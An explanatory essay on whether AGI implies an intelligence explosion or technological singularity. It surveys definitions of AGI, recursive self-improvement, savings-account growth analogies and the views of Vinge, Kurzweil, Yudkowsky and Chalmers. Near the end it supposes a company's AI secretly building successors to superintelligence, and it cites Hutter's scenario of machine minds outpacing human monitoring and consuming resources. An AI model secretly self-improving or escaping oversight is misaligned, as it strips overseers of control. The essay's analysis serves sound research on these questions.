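# Does artificial general intelligence imply an intelligence explosion or a technological singularity?

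## The question and the words it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches a typical person across most cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about the exact threshold. Many people who expect AGI also expect machines far more intelligent than any person to follow soon afterwards and transform the world. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thought it "natural enough" to suppose that once human-level AI exists, AI above the human level will be "just around the corner". Thorstad, a philosopher who disputes the idea, says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers support it.

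People often state the inference as a single step. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), an American radio piece, told listeners that AI "sort of builds itself leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities". That sentence runs together two separate events, AI building itself and its capabilities growing explosively. The transformation of the world would be a third. Someone could accept one of these and still doubt the next.

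### From AGI to a singularity, link by link

The chain starts with the step from AGI to automated AI research, which means AI doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. A typical person cannot design a training algorithm, so a machine that only matched a typical person at every task would be of limited use in an AI laboratory. Real systems are unlikely to have such even abilities. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that current models already surpass people at many tasks, so the first AGI will too. It is uncertain whether AI research will be one of those tasks.

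The next step is from automated AI research to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of AI designs a more capable one. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human level across virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it can only play Go.

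The mechanism that would drive an explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. This process does not require a program that rewrites its own code. In the version that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, AI agents, people, automated tests and computers all take part. Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that nobody has reached that point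 and that reaching it is not inevitable.

The last step in the chain is from an intelligence explosion to a technological singularity, a change in technology and society so fast or deep that people living before it could not foresee or steer what follows. An explosion could take place almost entirely inside data centres, without the changes to factories, hospitals, governments and homes that a singularity would require. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) captures the same difference by separating "narrow" AI abilities, useful for improving AI itself, from the "broad" abilities that the wider economy needs. The narrow abilities might improve rapidly while the broad ones do not.

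In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism behind that process. These definitions are useful, but they also call this "a clear chain of causal dependencies", and definitions alone don't establish that the mechanism is strong enough to produce the end state.

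The question is live in late 2026 because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In June, Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, put the share of production code written by Anthropic's own model, Claude, at 80%. In November the safety research group METR found Anthropic's models improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, mostly because of AI, with people still in control of the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

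### Feedback, exponential growth and diminishing returns

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its later input. In a savings account, for example, the bank adds interest to the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest the following year.

A saver who knows that the loop exists still needs to know the interest rate, and whether and how it changes as the balance grows, to predict how rich they will become. Suppose someone puts £1,000 into each of three accounts and adds nothing more.

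The fixed-rate account pays 10% interest a year. Its balance grows exponentially, which means that it rises by the same percentage every year. It takes a little over seven years to double, whether the account holds a thousand pounds or a million.

The shrinking-rate account pays 10% on the first thousand pounds, 5% on the second thousand, 2.5% on the third, and so on. This is an example of diminishing returns, where each further unit brings less than the one before. Interest keeps raising the balance, and a larger balance still earns more interest. But the yearly interest can never exceed £200, so the balance's percentage growth falls towards zero.

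The rising-rate account pays a percentage that goes up in step with the balance: 10% on £1,000, 20% on £2,000, 40% on £4,000.

| Account | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking rate | £1,553 | £2,255 | £3,077 |
| Fixed rate | £1,611 | £2,594 | £4,177 |
| Rising rate | £1,800 | £6,129 | about £16 million |

If the bank credited interest on the rising-rate account continuously instead of once a year, the balance would go to infinity at exactly ten years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this extreme case, which is a stricter usage than most.

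In this analogy, the balance is the ability of AI systems, and the interest is the improvements that AI contributes to its successors. Progress can fizzle out, continue at a steady exponential pace, or speed up. The rising-rate account corresponds to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power, just as the saver adds no new money. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses that condition to distinguish an explosion from the present situation. Some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that using AI speeds up their research. For a software-driven explosion, the loop would have to become strong enough to accelerate progress even if the laboratories hired nobody and bought no more chips.

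Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers confuse feedback loops, the ability to automate research, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion, and that some treat full automation of AI research as enough for acceleration. It need not be enough, just as all three savings accounts run without the saver's help but only one takes off. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three claims for much the same reason: that AI can assist research, that better AI can strengthen that assistance, and that research can become autonomous enough to keep the improvement going. There is now plenty of good evidence that AI assists research, but it does not by itself establish either of the stronger claims.

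It is hard to tell from early balances which account one holds, because after five years all three are within £250 of one another. Genewein and colleagues raise this difficulty about AI, where some forces speed progress up while others slow it down, and the difference between them is hard to measure near the start. No real bank could honour the rising-rate contract for long. Genewein and colleagues write that in finite systems, limits usually slow growth well before it reaches a mathematical singularity, so the curve bends into an S. Nobody knows where that bend would come for AI research done by AI.

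### Four strengths of "implies"

"AGI implies a singularity" can be a claim of four different strengths. Words such as "must" and "cannot" are often ambiguous in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples: nobody can be both a bachelor and married, because of what "bachelor" means; nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature; and nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. A person can accept such a claim in one sense and reject it in another without contradiction.

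The implication might be **true by definition**, like the remark about bachelors. Some uses of the words come close to making it so. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, and *The singularity* (Chalmers 2012), his reply to critics, treats the two terms as interchangeable. In that usage, an explosion is automatically a singularity, even if society hardly changes. Similarly, if someone defined AGI as a machine that can do AI research, the step from AGI to automated research would also hold automatically. Nobody learns anything about the future from such definitions. In the second case, the question becomes whether anyone will build a machine that fits the more demanding definition.

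A more substantial claim is that a singularity is **bound to happen given how the world works**. Heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container raises its pressure. The laws of nature guarantee this, whereas the meaning of "bachelor" guarantees that bachelors are unmarried. PhilPapers' *Nomological Necessity* uses the gas example to explain the difference. This kind of claim about AGI is hard to defend because one would have to show that neither diminishing returns, nor a shortage of computing power, nor any human decision could prevent AGI from leading to a singularity.

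Many people probably mean only that a singularity is **probable** once AGI exists. This claim allows for exceptions, but a singularity can be unlikely by this route even if each of the three links is likely. If each link has a 75% chance of holding, given that the links before it have held, the chance that all three hold is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

The last reading is that AGI leads to a singularity **unless something intervenes**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives a standard case of a conclusion that is reasonable but open to defeat: a man crossing the street will normally reach the other side, though a truck may hit him halfway. Chalmers states his own conclusion at this strength, holding that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create more intelligent systems,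 such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a lack of desire to go on.

A clause like that can leave a claim with no content. A thread loaded beyond its strength breaks, unless something like a magnet cancels the pull of the weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) uses this example to show how hard it is to list every such exception in advance. But if "unless something intervenes" covers anything that might save the thread, the prediction becomes "it will break unless it doesn't". Chalmers sees this danger and counts something as a defeater only if it stops systems from using an ability they really have. If they never had the ability, his claim is false. He admits that the border is blurry and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it. This matters more than his brief treatment suggests, because a shortage of computing power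 is one of the most likely reasons for an explosion to stall.

The street example also shows why evidence against one of these claims may not refute another. If trucks hit most people who set out across a road, someone who sets out probably won't reach the far side, but it is still true that people get across unless something hits them. If the road instead has a deep trench down the middle, people fail to cross even when nothing hits them, so the "unless" claim is false as well.

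Like the trucks, a worldwide ban that halted AI research at the human level would be strong evidence against a probable singularity, but no evidence against the claim that AGI leads to one unless something intervenes. Like the trench, a discovery that each generation of AI can improve its successor by less and less, until the gains almost vanish, would count against both claims. Describing a coherent world in which AGI arrives and nothing much follows refutes the claim that a singularity follows by definition, but doesn't change the odds of one in the actual world.

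Concluding "probably" from "unless something intervenes" therefore requires a separate judgement about how likely the interventions are. Prinz (2013) makes this point about Chalmers's argument, saying that superintelligence may be likely without being inevitable, and that its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are.

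## What a machine must be able to do to count as AGI

Whether AGI would lead to automated AI research depends partly on how capable a machine must be to count as AGI. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, meant machines that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Later writers have set several different thresholds.

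### Where the definitions set the bar

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions and proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To reach a level as a general system, an AI must perform at that standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It does not need a body, and it does not have to be in use. The chatbots of 2023 were at the Emerging level. "Competent AGI" was closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

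The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A machine's English prose, for instance, is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. By the same rule, a machine at the 50th percentile in AI research would match a typical AI researcher, who is far better at it than a typical member of the public. But the machine has to reach the standard only on *most* tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify the proportion, though they expect it to be very high and short of 100%. AI research could be among the exceptions, so a Competent AGI might do it as well as a typical professional or might be unable to do it.

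*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", measured by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10%, and a machine must score 100% to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Because a high total can hide such a gap, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the score for every domain.

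The battery leaves out specialised professional knowledge, and its mathematics stops at calculus, so a machine could get full marks and still be no use in an AI laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate name, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and they expect it could arrive before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that the battery's definition also does not settle whether performing well when prompted is enough. A laboratory using machines that act only when prompted would still need people to decide what to ask them.

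OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", a standard that Morris and colleagues place at their Exceptional level. AI research is valuable work, but it employs a tiny share of the workforce, so a system could again meet the definition without being able to do it. Such a system would be odd, though, because a machine that outperformed people at software engineering, statistics and technical management, with little supervision, would have most of what an AI laboratory needs. Of all these definitions, this is the one under which AGI is most likely to be able to automate AI research.

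The definition of AGI also has financial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify that claim, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

### A measure with no threshold

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent, human or not. They first defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one head is a good strategy if the coins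 are fair, but a better player also watches for biased coins and adapts.

The Legg-Hutter measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Favouring simple ones also rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

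An AI laboratory is in principle one of these environments, but describing it would take so many bits that an agent that failed in it would lose almost nothing from its score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes each environment. Under this measure, general intelligence is a matter of degree, and the human level is just one point on a long scale.

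In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use that picture and mark two rough regions on the scale. Their AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, which is not quite right, because the median *skilled* person performs far better than the median person on any task that few people can do.

In their test for superintelligence, the tens of thousands of experts have ten years and may use only the technology of 2010, so that they can't win by building a superintelligence themselves. The machine should finish in a year or less. This is a much higher standard than the top level of Morris and colleagues, which a system reaches by outperforming every individual. A machine that could out-think any single scientist, but not a whole research field, would be superintelligent by Morris and colleagues' standard but not by this one. Chalmers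 calls human-level, above-human and superintelligent machines AI, AI+ and AI++. How far apart AGI and superintelligence are, and so how much an explosion would have to achieve, depends on which definitions of the two a writer uses.

### Four machines

None of these definitions requires the ability to do AI research. Considering particular machines makes it easier to judge whether an AGI would have that ability anyway. The table leaves out the Legg-Hutter measure because it has no threshold to pass.

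| Machine | Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | AGI (OpenAI) | AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Could it do AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of a median person | Doubtful | No | No | Yes | No, unless it can learn to |
| A million fast copies of it | Doubtful | No | Unclear | Yes | Some, by search or by training |
| Superhuman at code, weak elsewhere | No | No | No | No | Possibly much of it |
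| AGI that costs more than a researcher | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Perhaps, but at a loss |

**The median machine**, like an ordinary person, could not do AI research, at least at first. But people can learn, and the roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI, one of the nine that Morris and colleagues discuss, requires that a machine be able to *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Some ordinary people could become competent research engineers after ten years of study. Nobody knows how many, and the answer matters more for machines than for people, because a machine that learned the job once could be copied.

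Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. An AI can read several books in seconds. More hardware can let it think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Its operators can move it to a better computer, pause it, back it up, or copy it along with everything it has learned. Copies can also pool their experience directly, even by averaging the adjustments calculated during each copy's training. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking in a year. That scale is plausible, since Genewein and colleagues calculate that the world could run ten billion times as much AI as it can now if recent trends in chips, spending and algorithms lasted another decade.

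Running more copies of a mind, or running it faster, does not by itself let it solve harder problems. If a proof is too hard for each of a million people, having them all read it at once will not help. Identical copies would probably also get stuck in the same places, so a million attempts by them at one problem would be worth less than a million attempts by different people. However, Legg and Hutter observe that with enough time, trying a vast number of solutions may work without much intelligence. Parts of AI research suit that approach because a computer can check whether a changed algorithm scores better, though each trial uses computing power. Training is more promising, because if one copy in a million learned to do research, its owners could copy that one and discard the rest. The best-trained copy's ability would then matter more than the typical copy's.

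**A superhuman programmer** that is poor at everything else fails every definition in the table. It would score 30% on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues if it got full marks in mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing, and zero elsewhere. It might still qualify as what they call Recursive AI if AI research needs little beyond those abilities. An intelligence explosion driven by such narrow systems would not require AGI.

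**An expensive AGI** still counts as AGI for Morris and colleagues, who consider only what a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave affordability out of their definition of AGI. They use a separate category, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. A laboratory would have little reason to use an AGI that cost more than the researcher it replaced, unless good researchers were impossible to hire or speed was worth paying for. High costs seem more likely to delay its use than to prevent it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a machine that cost $64 million a year to do the work of a researcher paid $1 million would cost $1 million a year after three years. They add that more advanced systems may need much more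 computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that current large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they consider. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the expert tier, and that nobody has to make revolutionary discoveries to be considered intelligent. They also argued that general intelligence does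 not require perfection, a body, human-like workings or the ability to do every task.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that good test scores are a poor guide to how a system handles anything new. They cite a study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The people and the models often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently. That is a serious weakness in a researcher, who constantly has to judge thin evidence.

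Recent results give less support to their wider claim that current systems remain brittle when they meet novelty. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by placing an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the goal itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The difference suggests that losing its earlier reasoning limited the model more than an inability to handle novelty did.

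The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different kind of objection in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Even if he is right that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence, the step from AGI to better AI depends only on what the machine does. A look-up table that printed improved training algorithms would speed up AI research as much as a thinking machine that wrote the same ones.

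Will Conner's objection bears more directly on that step. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and says Chen and colleagues dismiss this too quickly. They compared LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle may well be intelligent, but people would have to keep thinking of questions for it, so the pace of research would depend partly on those people.

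By the autumn, company leaders were making the claim too. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society noted that neither named a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, implicitly disagreed in October, putting AGI two to three years away. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has said that AI still needs to learn continuously from experience, remember better, and reason more consistently.

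In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot fully drive themselves, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Chen and colleagues had reserved this sort of achievement for their superhuman tier. Genewein and colleagues require superiority across virtually all domains, so the proof does not meet their standard for superintelligence.

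Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. Two people who agree on every fact about GPT-6 Astra can disagree about whether it is AGI if one applies Chen's test and the other requires continual learning.

### If AGI is already here

If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI has existed since February 2026 at the latest. Ten months later, people still direct AI research and most of daily life is still recognisable, so AGI as they define it does not immediately bring a singularity. Anyone who expected the first AGI to transform the world within days was wrong or meant something else by AGI.

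AGI could still lead to a singularity more slowly. Suppose that after AGI a singularity is equally likely to begin in any month, provided it has not already begun. If the average wait were one month, the chance of ten months passing without one would be less than one in 20,000. If the average wait were ten years, the chance would be about 92%, so ten months without a singularity would be almost no evidence against this slower link.

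The machines that Chen and colleagues call AGI may also lack an ability that an intelligence explosion requires, such as running a research programme without people. If so, their failure to set one off is little evidence about machines that have that ability. Reserving the word AGI for those more capable machines links AGI more strongly to automated AI research, but it means that AGI has not arrived and that the past ten months have not tested the link.

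## What people mean by an intelligence explosion and by a singularity

When Elon Musk welcomed the world to the "Singularity", he used a word with several meanings. Writers have applied it to technological change too fast for people to follow, the arrival of minds greater than human ones, and growth that goes to infinity. Someone can believe one of these is under way and deny the others. "Intelligence explosion" has a shorter history, but current papers use it in two incompatible ways.

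### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever-faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that, because of this acceleration, humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

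Ulam was summarising, so nobody can tell which of the two men chose the word. Both were mathematicians, and in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. The function 1/x behaves more simply near zero, where it grows without limit. If Ulam meant "essential singularity" technically, the phrase suggests a future that nobody can extrapolate to, more than one of infinite growth. But one word in a memoir is weak evidence for that reading, and Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

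The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made greater-than-human intelligence central to the idea of a singularity. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this usage to an article he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He thought this was already a practical problem for novelists, who needed a nuclear war to hold progress back if they wanted to write an intelligible story set more than a century ahead.

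Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the reasoning in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection, which tests variations in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds greater than human ones would open a similar gap again, and they could create still greater minds in even less time. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered AI as only one of the routes to such minds.

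Vinge also distinguished his idea of the singularity from von Neumann's, which seemed to him to be about ordinary progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence" of the singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected more technical riches than society would ever properly absorb.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a mass audience and broadened its meaning again. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil's main thesis is that technology improves exponentially, and he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. By that estimate, the twentieth century achieved about 20 years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the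 twenty-first would achieve about 20,000 years' worth. He expected people to merge with their machines. He also expected growth to stay finite, and thought that only people who had not enhanced themselves would see a rupture in history.

Kurzweil presented Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words and took it to express Kurzweil's thesis that progress is exponential. But Ulam wrote only that progress was accelerating, and many accelerating curves are not exponential.

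### Three schools that can deny one another's claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mixing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of the **accelerating change** school, which includes Kurzweil, is that technological change speeds up further change, so the future will bring more change than people expect from what they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when inventions such as AI will arrive.

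The core claim of Vinge's **event horizon** school is that minds smarter than people will make a future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a mind's choices takes a mind at least as smart. For example, predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing as well as Deep Blue.

The **intelligence explosion** school includes Yudkowsky and the statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in 1965. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop runs like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the process.

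Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099. The strong event-horizon claim implies that this forecast is hopeless, because superhuman minds will be making the decisions by then. If the strong explosion claim is true, progress will depart from the old trend as soon as machines that think faster than people take over the design work.

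Someone can also accept one school's view while rejecting much of what the others believe. Believers in accelerating change can deny that any machine will ever design its successor, since human engineers with steadily better tools might sustain the acceleration. Vinge expected runaway improvement, but the event-horizon claim does not depend on it, because a single mind far above the human level could make the future unpredictable even if it never improved itself. Believers in an explosion can deny that technology has been accelerating up to now and that the result is wholly unpredictable.

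That last denial seems right. A spectator who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still expect it to beat an amateur. Similarly, people might foresee that a superintelligence would reach some goal without foreseeing how. But they would have to know the goal, as the spectator knows that Deep Blue's goal is to win.

### Chalmers's three senses and the present disagreement

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he regards as the core one, it is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, in which machines design better machines. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

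Chalmers illustrates the strict sense with a machine that takes two years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If every successor improves on the last by the same proportions, the next generation takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years.

Chalmers accepts that no real computer could keep this up, but he thinks both speed and intelligence might still rise far beyond the human level. Judging by his numbers, speed would reach its limits first. After 20 generations, with two minutes of the four years left, the machines would be a million times faster than the first one but less than seven times as intelligent, though it is unclear what a multiple of intelligence means. If physical limits stopped the explosion, it might therefore have increased speed far more than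 intelligence. Vinge doubted that extreme speed alone was worth much, and asked whether a dog that thought for a thousand years would reach any human insight.

Writers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has to involve infinity. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers required only a rapid rise to superintelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called a rapid rise far beyond the human level an "intelligence explosion" and infinite intelligence in finite time an "intelligence singularity". In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going "to infinity in finite time", which Hutter had called an intelligence singularity.

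Cunningham and colleagues have names for less extreme outcomes. They call AI research "automatable" once AI can make technological improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, even if laboratories still employ people. Self-sustaining acceleration is a further step, and it could change the world a great deal without any quantity becoming infinite.

Their choice of definition affects how they read Good, who said that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could out-design people. They reply that it may not follow if new ideas become harder to find. That is a serious objection, but Good predicted that machines would leave human intelligence far behind and never mentioned infinity. Evidence that growth stays finite would not refute that prediction unless it also showed that growth stops only a little above the human level.

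The meaning of "singularity", by contrast, has broadened. Genewein and colleagues observe that only hyperbolic growth, like that of the rising-rate savings account, leads to an actual singularity. But people commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid take-off from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, even if the growth has no mathematical singularity. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that a series of transformations across many areas of science and technology may be a better picture than a single large step.

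The meaning of a forecast depends on which of these definitions it uses. A 10% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2035 is a substantial claim in Chalmers's sense. Taken literally in the sense of Cunningham and colleagues, the chance is zero, because no physical system can become infinitely capable. A model that goes to infinity is still informative, mainly as a warning that growth will be very fast until something the model leaves out slows it down.

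### Three cases

**Steady exponential progress** might continue until nobody can foresee the world ten years ahead. Kurzweil would call that a singularity, as would anyone using Chalmers's loose sense of the word, but Vinge would only if greater-than-human minds were causing the progress. It is not an intelligence explosion by anyone's definition. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, seemed to have something like this in mind in July 2026, when he said the singularity was under way but described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

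Kevin Kelly attacked this notion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium that he reposted two decades later. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks almost vertical at its right-hand end, wherever the chart stops. If the chart is extended by ten years, the section that looked vertical becomes a gentle slope, and the new end looks almost vertical instead. If Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same curve in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening in his own time.

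Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential looks the same at every point. This undercuts his book's talk of a "knee of the curve", since the position of the knee depends on the scale of the axes. But he argued that the same doubling can matter far more at a higher level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a chart but had far greater consequences. Kurzweil is right about this, but it means his singularity consists in the technology's effects rather than the shape of the curve. A chart of computing power cannot date the singularity unless we also know how much computing power it takes to transform society.

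**A rapid rise that levels off** far above the human level would be an intelligence explosion for Chalmers, Hutter and Yudkowsky, but Cunningham and colleagues would call it a "growth spurt". They think such spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of building AI more than others, and some parts have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's possible efficiency can at most double in efficiency. If the limit were high enough, though, the eventual slowdown would hardly matter to the people whom the machines had overtaken.

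Whether a curve goes to infinity can also depend on the choice of scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill approaches perfect play, which scores 1. Its score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 but never passes 1. If we instead score the program by 1 divided by the gap between its original score and 1, the scores become 10, 100 and 1,000. They go to infinity as the program nears perfect play, although its chess is the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, so he thinks this mathematical singularity would probably involve no real explosion.

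The same problem arises with existing measures of AI. METR rates models by "time horizon", which is roughly how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model that completed at least half of tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. A definition that relies on infinity needs a scale on which an infinite value is meaningful, and nobody has such a scale for general intelligence.

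An intelligence explosion can occur without a singularity under some definitions of the latter. Suppose a company's AI secretly designs a string of successors over six months and reaches superintelligence. This is an intelligence explosion, and also a singularity in Chalmers's usage. It is not yet a singularity by Kurzweil's definition, because it has not transformed human life. Vinge's view is harder to apply, because minds greater than human ones now exist and everyone's forecasts may be worthless, but the people relying on those forecasts do not know it.

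### Insiders and outsiders

Whether a future seems unpredictable or ordinary may depend on the observer. Hutter explores this by imagining a society of software minds, the insiders, who live in a virtual world on ever more powerful computers while biological people, the outsiders, watch.

If the computers improve without taking up more matter, the outsiders at first see the insiders' activity speed up. They can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. Eventually their instruments are too slow, and they can monitor only coarse physical properties of the machines. The insiders would also have reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still associate what they saw with intelligence. If the computers instead take up more and more matter, the outsiders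 would certainly notice, because they would be losing the resources they live on.

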